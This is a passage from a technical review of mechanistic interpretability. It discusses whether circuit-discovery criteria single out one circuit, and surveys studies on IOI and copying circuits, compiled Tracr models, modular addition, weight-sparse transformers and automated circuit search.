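The second condition excludes many parts. Once removing a part seriously disrupts the full model, the damage to the full model is no longer comparable with the damage to the bare circuit. In the numpy example, removing some parts damaged the full model more than the bare circuit. The test also misses a hidden duplicate if the circuit already contains two others, as in the earlier example with three interchangeable routes.

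Vigouroux and Sharkey checked the test on a tiny model that they had trained to copy a number in two separate attention layers, either of which was enough. The test revealed that the decomposition had missed many of the redundant parts. The test found no hidden duplicates in the numpy and pandas circuit, but it found preliminary signs of them in the CSS circuit. Deleting the listed CSS parts might therefore not remove all of the model's knowledge of CSS.

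## Whether there is only one circuit to find

Anyone who calls a diagram "the complete circuit" for a task assumes that the task has only one circuit. Several circuits might explain the same prompts equally well, in which case finding one would not rule out the others. The model might also use different circuits for different prompts, which would contradict the sixth premise of the optimistic argument, that one diagram fits all prompts of the task.

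### Minimality

The whole network is always faithful and complete, so those two requirements can't single out a useful circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore added a third, minimality, which means that a circuit contains no unnecessary parts. For a node v in the circuit C, and a set K of other nodes in C, the minimality score is

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

A node v's minimality score is the change in the circuit's logit difference when a researcher removes v after already removing K, a set of other nodes in the circuit. A circuit is minimal if every node has a high score for at least one choice of K. The choice of K matters for nodes such as backup heads, which score close to zero unless K contains the heads they back up.

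For every head in the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found a set K that gave a score of at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. This is a low threshold, because 1% of 3.56 is less than 0.04 and only one of each head's 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible sets K has to reach it. The result is good evidence that every head in the diagram has some effect, but it doesn't show that the circuit is the smallest one that would pass.

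Niels and Iván's example, in which node A does the whole task and the constants +1 and −1 cancel, shows how a circuit can be minimal and still contain a smaller one that is just as good. Under zero ablation, and with K empty, the scores are:

| Circuit | Node removed | F before | F after | Minimality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, +1, −1 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, +1, −1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, +1, −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
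| A | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The circuit with all three nodes is the full model, so it is faithful and complete, and the table shows that it is also minimal. The circuit with only A passes all three tests too.

Someone who started with the larger circuit and removed one node at a time would never reach the smaller one, because the first removal breaks the model. Testing pairs of nodes would solve this case, but not one with three constants that add up to zero. Mean ablation would again avoid the problem, because both constants would score zero and a researcher would drop them.

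### Whether the criteria single out one circuit

Hanna and colleagues claimed that a faithful and complete circuit should be nearly unique. This is plausible for small circuits, because two circuits that both include everything the model uses can differ only in parts it doesn't use. The cancelling constants are an exception, though perhaps a harmless one.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network has only one valid explanation. They trained MLPs on Boolean functions, which take and return values of 0 or 1, and kept the networks small enough for a computer to try every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced a network's output without error, and a single circuit usually had several valid interpretations. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. Many incompatible circuits remained even among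 those that were both faithful and minimal.

Redundant nodes can produce many faithful circuits. Suppose ten nodes each copy the input, and any one of them is enough to produce the output. Every circuit with at least one of these nodes then reproduces the output, so 1,023 circuits are perfectly faithful, and ten of them have only one node. Only the circuit with all ten nodes is complete in Wang and colleagues' sense. The brute-force results concern only faithfulness, meaning that a circuit reproduces the output without error, so they don't directly refute a claim about circuits that are also complete. They do show that a researcher who tests only faithfulness and size has little reason to think a circuit is the only one.

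*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains when further experiments can narrow the choice to one circuit. Its example is an OR gate whose two senders, nodes A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1. A circuit sets every node outside it to 0, so intervening on those nodes doesn't change its output. The next table shows the outputs of the model and three circuits under different interventions.

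| Intervention | Model | Only A | Only B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

Without interventions, all three circuits match the model. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the one with both nodes but doesn't distinguish between the other two, because swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged. When interventions are included, only the circuit with both nodes matches the model in every row. As long as at least one circuit matches the model on every test, adding tests can only shrink the set of circuits that do.

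Setting a node to 1 can reveal an omission that ablation misses. Suppose the model has three copies of X, at nodes A, B and D, but the circuit lists only A and B. Removing any one node changes neither the model's output nor the circuit's. But if a researcher sets D to 1, the model always outputs 1 while the circuit still outputs X.

However, requiring a match under more interventions can lead to a larger circuit. In the example with the cancelling constants, setting +1 to 0 changes the full model's output but not the output of the circuit that contains only A, so this test would favour the larger circuit. In a real network, almost any component can change the output if a researcher sets it to an extreme enough value, and a circuit without that component would get the result wrong. With enough interventions, the only circuit that always matched the model might be the entire network. To get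 one small circuit, a researcher has to choose which interventions the diagram should predict, and the circuit is then unique only for that choice.

*The Dead Salmons* also points out that in larger networks nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits, since a redundant route may be active only in some contexts. When several circuits fit the evidence, it recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

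### Different circuits for the same copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues looked for multiple circuits in trained language models. The models' task is to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. For example, after "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict "D". Each prompt in the study has five random words, a target word to predict, ten distracting words and then the first five words again.

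They sorted the words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and made separate prompts from each band and from a mixture of all four. The rule for finding the answer is always the same, so if the task had one circuit, the band shouldn't matter. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh sets of prompts for each of these five conditions, which produced 75 circuits.

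The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges in both divided by the number of edges in either. In the largest model, this overlap averaged 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Two equally large circuits with an overlap of 0.385 share about 56% of their edges, so repeating the search with new prompts from the same band changed almost half of the circuit. Changing the band made a small but statistically reliable difference.

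The circuits might still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues first took the edges that appeared in all five conditions, which in the largest model gave only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges that appeared in just one band's circuit raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the other conditions, compared with 1 point for the same number of random edges. Edges that looked specialised for rare words, for example, helped almost as much with common ones. In every model except the smallest, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the edges found in all five lacked.

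When Makou and colleagues removed any one of the 75 circuits from its model, accuracy fell to 0.44% or less, so there was no sign of another circuit that could do the task without any of the removed edges. Unlike nodes A and B in the earlier example, which are independent alternatives, these circuits seem to share some indispensable steps and differ in which useful connections they include around those steps. Because ACDC's result depends on which edges it has already removed, small differences between prompts can change which of these connections it keeps.

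To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In those six, the overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes it less likely that the copying circuits looked interchangeable only because the test was too weak.

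The circuits are not perfectly interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were 72% accurate on the rarer words. The circuits from rarer words are larger, which may explain the difference. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, this asymmetry mostly reversed, although edges specific to one band again helped almost equally on the other bands.

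The results also show why a test of nodes can miss the problem. The largest model had low accuracy when Makou and colleagues ablated every edge except those shared by all five conditions. Its accuracy rose by 85 percentage points when they instead kept all outgoing connections from the nodes in this shared part. Wang and colleagues also tested nodes, so many different sets of arrows between the same 26 heads would have received the same faithfulness score.

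### Different circuits for IOI

Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the prompts. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) mostly varied the method, using IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who made different but defensible choices would describe the model the same way. Mahale combined published options for seven choices, including how to score edges, what to replace activations with and how to choose a circuit's size. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

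The median overlap between two circuits was only 4%. Mahale also used a fixed procedure to turn each circuit into a short description of where the computation happens and how many components it involves. In the most common description, which came from 41% of the circuits, the computation happens mainly in the early layers and involves many components. In the next most common, from 28%, it happens mainly in the late layers and involves few components.

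Mahale argues that these circuits can't be interchangeable versions of one mechanism, because they succeed on different sentences. For a typical pair, either both circuits were right or both were wrong on 60% of the sentences. But two circuits can agree this often by luck, so Mahale also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

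Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.015.

Much of the apparent conflict with the copying results comes from which circuits the two studies compared. Mahale's circuits range from 10 to 10,000 edges, with about a third at the minimum and more than a quarter at the maximum. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can overlap by at most 0.1%, and such pairs make up 18% of all pairs. The median overlap of 4% therefore partly reflects differences in size.

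Many of the small circuits also don't do the task. Average accuracy was as low as 51% for some circuit sizes, where guessing would give about 50%. Two circuits that are both guessing will have a kappa near zero whether or not GPT-2 small has several working mechanisms. For the four larger models in the copying study, every circuit kept at least 80% of its model's accuracy.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because kappa was below 0.05 at every size, even where the circuits were right on 95% of sentences. For circuits this accurate, kappa mainly depends on whether their few errors fall on the same sentences. Intact GPT-2 small almost never makes an error on IOI, so most of these errors must come from leaving parts out or from the ablation. A low kappa shows that the circuits fail on different sentences, but not that they reach the right answer in different ways when they succeed.

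The copying circuits may be no better by this measure. Makou and colleagues report that, for all but the smallest model, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts, and they treat this as evidence that the circuits behave alike. But their circuits were right on 88–96% of prompts from their own band, so two circuits with completely independent errors would still agree on about 79–92% of prompts. The two studies therefore seem to disagree more about whether "the same mechanism" requires the same errors than about what the circuits do.

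They also varied different things. As Miller and colleagues argued, a circuit has to do a different job under each type of ablation, so some of Mahale's circuits are answers to different questions. It would be more worrying if analysts got incompatible answers to the same question.

One of Mahale's results is stronger because it compares only circuits with the same number of edges. Even then, the two circuits in a pair pointed to different layers (early, middle or late) in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The method therefore gives some information about where the computation happens, but not reliably enough for one analyst's answer to be conclusive. Both studies used automatic methods, but a researcher who works by hand has to make most of the same choices, usually only once, so nobody sees what the other choices would have produced.

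### Different groups of neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied groups of neurons small enough to test every subset. Yavuz gave three models with 1–1.7 billion parameters two-step questions. For example, answering "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" involves identifying the main character, Simba, and then his father's killer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

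Across the three models, replacing a selected group of 12 neurons made the intermediate answer more likely than the right one in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Replacing a few neurons was usually enough to change the answer, and sometimes replacing one was. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

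The neurons' effects roughly added up, which offers a simpler explanation for this than two separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 0.6. If the lead is 2, any four neurons are enough to reverse it, so the group can be split into three separate subsets that each do so. If the lead is 5, it takes at least nine neurons, and any two subsets of nine share at least six. The number of separate subsets therefore depends on the size of the lead, even though the neurons act in the same way in both cases.

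Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 cases where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the data, so the exact numbers should be read with caution. These neurons look more like an ADDER gate with a threshold on its output than like an OR gate. A complete diagram would include all the neurons that contribute, even though many smaller groups are enough to change the answer.

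According to Yavuz, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports several sparse, faithful circuits with different structures for the same task in large language models. In one very sparse circuit, no single edge was essential. A researcher who tested minimality only by removing each edge on its own, with K empty, would conclude that every edge in that circuit was unnecessary.

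### Different circuits for different prompts

The prompts compared so far differ in wording but require the same computation. The sixth premise is more at risk when the form of the sentence changes. For IOI, the evidence from 2024 is mixed. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on altered prompts, including some that repeat the indirect object, where the algorithm in the published diagram should fail. The model reused all of the circuit's heads, but with extra connections into them. In the same year, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the published circuit fails systematically on certain ordinary inputs. The same list of heads can therefore be useful for many prompts even though the arrows between them need to change.

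To see such changes directly, a researcher needs a separate circuit for each prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced a method for this called ACC++. It needs only one run of the model and no altered sentence. It starts from the same expression for a head's attention score that Kamath and colleagues used, the product of the streams at the two positions and the matrix W_QK. The method has four steps:

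1. Use a standard matrix decomposition to split W_QK into pairs of directions, one for each side of the score.
2. Split the stream into the outputs of earlier components. The score is now a sum of terms, each for one component writing in one direction.
3. Estimate how much each term contributes to the final attention weight, which also depends on the scores at other positions.
4. Remove the terms in order of importance until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed terms are the signals that made the head attend there.

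Franco and colleagues started with the components that directly affect the answer and worked backwards through the model in the same way. On IOI, the circuit for a single prompt in GPT-2 small had an average of 85 nodes and 154 edges. They then compared the circuits for different prompts by counting the combinations of edge and direction that the circuits shared, and grouped similar circuits.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups according to the order of the names, one for sentences such as "Mary and John … John gave" and another for sentences such as "John and Mary … John gave". The rest of the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed a larger number of small groups that followed the wording of the templates.

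In GPT-2 small, many signals were the same for both name orders, but those received by name mover head 9.9 were very different. When the indirect object came second, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack gave", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues' automatic method labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the indirect object came first, the labels were vaguer and related to repetition and parallel structure. Franco and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms help the same head do its job.

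Part of this difference would occur even with a single mechanism. The position signal that Wang and colleagues found has to reverse when the names change places, so the incoming signals for the two orders should point in roughly opposite directions, as they did. But a reversal alone can't explain the two groups, because the comparison only counted which edges and directions each prompt used, and a signal that reverses along the same direction would still count as shared. The groups are therefore better evidence for two mechanisms than the opposite signals are.

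The labels are weak evidence. A language model wrote them, another step of the same automatic procedure checked them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had labels that passed a test for fitting better than chance. ACC++ also doesn't trace what causes an MLP to write a signal, so two circuits that look different could have a common origin further back, and two that look alike could have different origins.

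Franco and colleagues found a similar mixture of shared and separate parts when they translated IOI into Spanish, French and Portuguese and tested a multilingual model. Its circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The model used mostly the same components across languages but often different signals, and more closely related languages had more similar circuits. The last result is tentative because four languages give only six pairs to compare.

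Whether one diagram fits all IOI prompts depends on how detailed it is. A list of heads can cover both name orders, but a diagram that also shows what passes between the heads probably needs at least two versions for GPT-2 small, and more for Pythia-160M. The published IOI diagram comes from averages over both orders, so it can include signals that matter mainly for one order without showing which order that is.

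The copying experiments suggest a test that Franco and colleagues did not report. A researcher could take the edges found for only one name order, add them to the edges shared by both orders, and measure how much they help on each order, then do the same with the edges found only for the other. If each group helped equally on both orders, the two groups would look like the interchangeable circuits in the copying task. If each helped only on its own order, as in the transformers trained on two rules, the sixth premise would be false even for sentences that differ only in which name comes first.

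## Small and specially built models that have been explained almost fully

The contents of an IOI diagram depend on which sentences the researchers choose and which effects they dismiss as too small. Explaining what every weight in a model does on every possible input would avoid both choices. Researchers have come close to this only with models that are very small or designed to be easy to explain.

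### Transformers compiled from a program

The surest way to get a fully explained transformer is to build it from an explanation. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention layers and MLPs can do. The compiler sets the weights without training, so every weight has a known purpose.

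One of these models outputs, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For "xaxx" the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The first MLP marks each character as 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if not, and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks up to the current position. The other head and the other MLP do nothing.

Even here, which circuit counts as correct depends on the type of ablation. The head uses each token's position, which it gets directly from the input. Positions are the same in every string, so resample-ablating the edge from the input to the head changes nothing, but zero-ablating it erases the positions and breaks the model. Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the correct circuit when they tested ACDC and two other search methods. All three methods used or approximated resample ablation, and none fully recovered the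 circuit. Miller and colleagues repeated the test, but compared the results with the circuit that is correct under resample ablation and adapted the two methods other than ACDC to work on edges. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

Everyone agrees on how this model works, and the only dispute is whether tracking positions is part of the task. Zero ablation is the better choice here for a diagram meant to be complete, because the head uses the positions on every string.

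When a model's mechanism is known, researchers can also identify explanations that fit its behaviour but are wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a toy model of Boolean logic. The transcoders could replace a multi-step chain with a sum of one-step connections. For example, if a model works out "A and B" in one layer and combines the result with C in the next, a feature that reads A, B and C together gives the same output without the intermediate step. This makes the collapsed chain of Copenhagen features in the attribution graph more worrying, since nobody knows the true mechanism there.

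Compiled models can be explained completely only because they are built from a known algorithm. Lindner and colleagues don't expect anyone to compile a full language model, and they recommend compiled models mainly for checking interpretability tools. A tool that fails on a compiled model has a clear problem, but one that succeeds may still fail on a trained network, which is usually much less tidy.

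### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that a small one-layer transformer had learned in training to add two numbers modulo 113. The network outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 113.

The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by adding angles. Let p be the modulus and w = 2πk/p, where the frequency k is a whole number that determines how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle. The algorithm has three steps:

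1. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention layer and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

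The last cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. Angles wrap around, so the network needs no separate division step.

With a single frequency and a modulus of 113, the best wrong answer always has a cosine within 0.002 of the right one. The network therefore adds up the cosines for several frequencies. The effect is easier to see with a modulus of 7:

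| Distance of c from the right answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency gives the right answer a lead of 0.38, and three give it a lead of 3.5.

Nanda and colleagues found evidence for this algorithm in the weights, the activations and the effects of ablation. The embedding used only a few frequencies, and the weights from the MLP to the logits consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at the same frequencies. Most neurons' activations were close to sums and products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. Removing the few frequencies the network used ruined its predictions, while removing all the others improved them.

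This is much stronger evidence than a faithfulness score, because the formula predicts the logit of every answer for every input, and there are only 12,769 inputs (113²). The second step is still not fully explained. An MLP neuron computes a weighted sum and sets negative results to zero, so it can't multiply two inputs directly, and showing that its output resembles a product doesn't explain how the neuron produces that output.

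The network was small enough to check exhaustively, but explaining it also depended on recognising the algorithm. A researcher who hadn't thought to look for frequencies would have seen only a dense table of weights. There may be no equally simple formula for how a language model chooses "Mary" over "John".

### Explanations as proofs

Anyone can measure the accuracy of a network with only 12,769 possible inputs by trying them all, without understanding how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a model makes it possible to prove its accuracy with less work. They studied small transformers without MLPs that output the largest of several numbers.

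There are about 17 million possible inputs of four numbers, each from a list of 64, and more than 10¹⁸ inputs of ten numbers, which is too many to try. But suppose an attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. We can then check how much more strongly the head attends to the larger number in each of the 4,096 ordered pairs, check the copying for each of the 64 numbers, and combine the worst cases. This proves a lower bound on accuracy, meaning that the model is right at least that often.

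The proof also has to allow for the weights that the explanation ignores. Suppose each weight matrix is the sum of a part S that the researcher understands and a remainder E. Two such matrices in a row give

(S₁ + E₁)(S₂ + E₂) = S₁S₂ + S₁E₂ + E₁S₂ + E₁E₂

The explanation covers only the first term. If nobody understands the remainders, the proof can only bound the size of the other three terms and must assume that they always push towards the wrong answer. Multiplying more matrices in a row creates more of these terms.

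In an invented example, a model is right on every input. The explained part gives the right answer a lead of 3 on half of the inputs, 2 on another 30%, and 1 on the remaining 20%. The guarantee depends on how much the unexplained part could reduce that lead:

| Largest possible reduction | Accuracy the proof guarantees |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 80% |
| 2.5 | 50% |
| 3.5 | 0% |

This explanation could score almost perfectly on an ablation test in all four cases, because the unexplained effects might be small or cancel on the inputs tested. The proof can't rely on them cancelling unless this is justified. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, and that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding. They identify the build-up of small, apparently unstructured errors as a major obstacle.

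A loose bound doesn't show that an explanation has missed anything important, since the unexplained remainder could be harmless noise. The standard is right for a guarantee but may be too strict for a diagram only meant to explain. Applying it was feasible here because the models were tiny and the task was simple enough for a person to guess the algorithm.

### Language models with very few connections

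In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which almost all the weights are zero. These models predict the next token of Python code, which makes them the closest of the four cases to ordinary language models.

In an ordinary model, superposition can create strong connections between unrelated features. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, calls these connections interference weights. They are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, but they look like part of the mechanism. A follow-up post to the OpenAI work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes avoiding interference weights as the main advantage of making the weights themselves sparse.

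Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide. After every update, the training procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually keeps fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

Gao and colleagues isolated circuits for 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The nodes are individual neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single entries that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and each edge is one non-zero weight. An automatic search chose which nodes to keep by minimising the error on the task plus a penalty for size, and replaced the others with their average values over the training text. At the same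 accuracy, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predict code equally well. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model made it much worse at the task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP is active on either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head attends to the opening mark by using the first neuron's signal as its key, and copies the mark's type by using the second neuron's signal as its value. The diagram explains both where the head attends and what it copies, which the first attribution graphs could not do.

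Even so, the circuit doesn't fully explain the components it contains. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some of these components also respond to other things in ordinary code.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head treats a high average as a nested list. Two tokens carrying the signal give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.02 among a hundred, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full, unpruned model did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction about the full model on new inputs is better evidence for the mechanism than the pruned circuit's accuracy.

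The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day examining each by hand. The third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was only partly clear. Their circuits also don't meet the full standard of causal scrubbing. They report one advantage of mean ablation over swapping activations between matched prompts. In one version of the variable task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping leaves the name unchanged and a search for the circuit can omit the part that copies it.

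Sparsity made these accounts possible, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, for both training and use. For a model of a given total size, allowing fewer non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ordinary ones.

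They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quote. The result is preliminary and doesn't show that the two models use the same circuit.

### Small circuits that the full model doesn't use

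A search that looks only for small, accurate circuits can find a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that their circuits are usually smaller than those of an ordinary model. Drori then gave the search a nonsense task, in which the model should continue a sentence about a woman with "when" and one about a man with "is". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. That is larger than the circuit of about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "she" or "he", but still small enough to be mistaken for a mechanism the model uses.

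Nodes can also change roles when the search removes the rest of the network. One node was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the pruned one, with the opposite sign. In another circuit, a head normally attended to the name, but after pruning it attended equally to every token. It still worked because the remaining value nodes carried almost nothing except the name.

Drori's clearest test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". If the two people always have opposite genders, a circuit can predict the pronoun from the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the circuit search 100 times on opposite-gender sentences, and 77 runs produced an accurate enough circuit. Many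 of these circuits failed almost completely on same-gender sentences, which suggests that they used the second rule.

Drori blames the search, not sparse training. The result doesn't directly undermine the OpenAI circuits, because Drori used zero ablation and different models. Mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have needed about 100 nodes even to choose a pronoun. Layer normalisation is part of the problem because it strengthens the few signals that remain after pruning, as it does in self-repair. When Drori kept the normalisation divisors from before pruning, the circuits became much larger.

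One commenter suggested adversarially choosing which nodes outside the circuit to ablate, much as parameter decomposition does during training. This would make a circuit less likely to succeed only because the effects of one particular set of ablations cancel out.

### A description for each weight

A circuit for one task can't show how much of a sparse model people understand overall. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead tested single MLP weights on general text. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters.

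They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. A rule counted as good if the first test recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and the second recovered at most 25%. For example, the rule for one weight in an OpenAI model was that the current token is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight only on those tokens recovered all the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none.

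The researchers counted a weight as reliably interpretable only if its rule kept working on ten fresh samples of text:

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, but about 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of the sparse models' parameters are explainable, but they include the zeros, which make up about 99% of the OpenAI model. Counting them is fair in one sense, because a zero rules out a connection, but it doesn't help explain the connections that remain.

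About a quarter of the weights with large effects had reliable rules. That figure probably underestimates how many of them have a simple role, because the rules mostly refer to one or two nearby tokens and can't describe a weight that depends on the meaning of a sentence. But even a perfect rule only predicts when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

### From Chinchilla to newer large models

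Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues had already tested hand analysis on a much larger model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). They wanted to know how Chinchilla turns its knowledge of the right answer to a multiple-choice question into the right letter.

In Chinchilla, the usual methods identified a small set of heads and MLPs that write the answer's letter to the output. Explaining the heads was harder. On ordinary questions, the researchers could reduce the queries, keys and values of the "correct letter" heads to a few dimensions without hurting performance. The queries and keys partly encoded an option's place in the list, such as "second item". When the options had random letters instead of A, B, C and D, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did. Chinchilla had none of the advantages of the smaller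 models, and the researchers did not claim to explain all its weights.

Later work on large models has automated more of the search for circuits. Attribution graphs trace features through commercial models, although people still group and label many of the nodes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes an automatic method that traces circuits through MLP neurons, which avoids the errors of a learned dictionary. Both approaches explain selected behaviours and leave out most of the model's weights.

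An automated agent can also learn to search for circuits, but so far only on a much smaller model. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an agent to remove edges from GPT-2 small while keeping the model's output close to the original. After training on variants of three tasks, including IOI, the agent found circuits for seven new tasks without further training. These circuits contained most of the heads that earlier researchers had identified, including 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement.

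The agent begins with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest for each task, so it can't find any edge outside that set. Its circuits for the new tasks had 480 to 1,175 edges, or 290 to 700 after some extra training on each task. Khadka automated only the search, so a person would still have to work out what those edges do.
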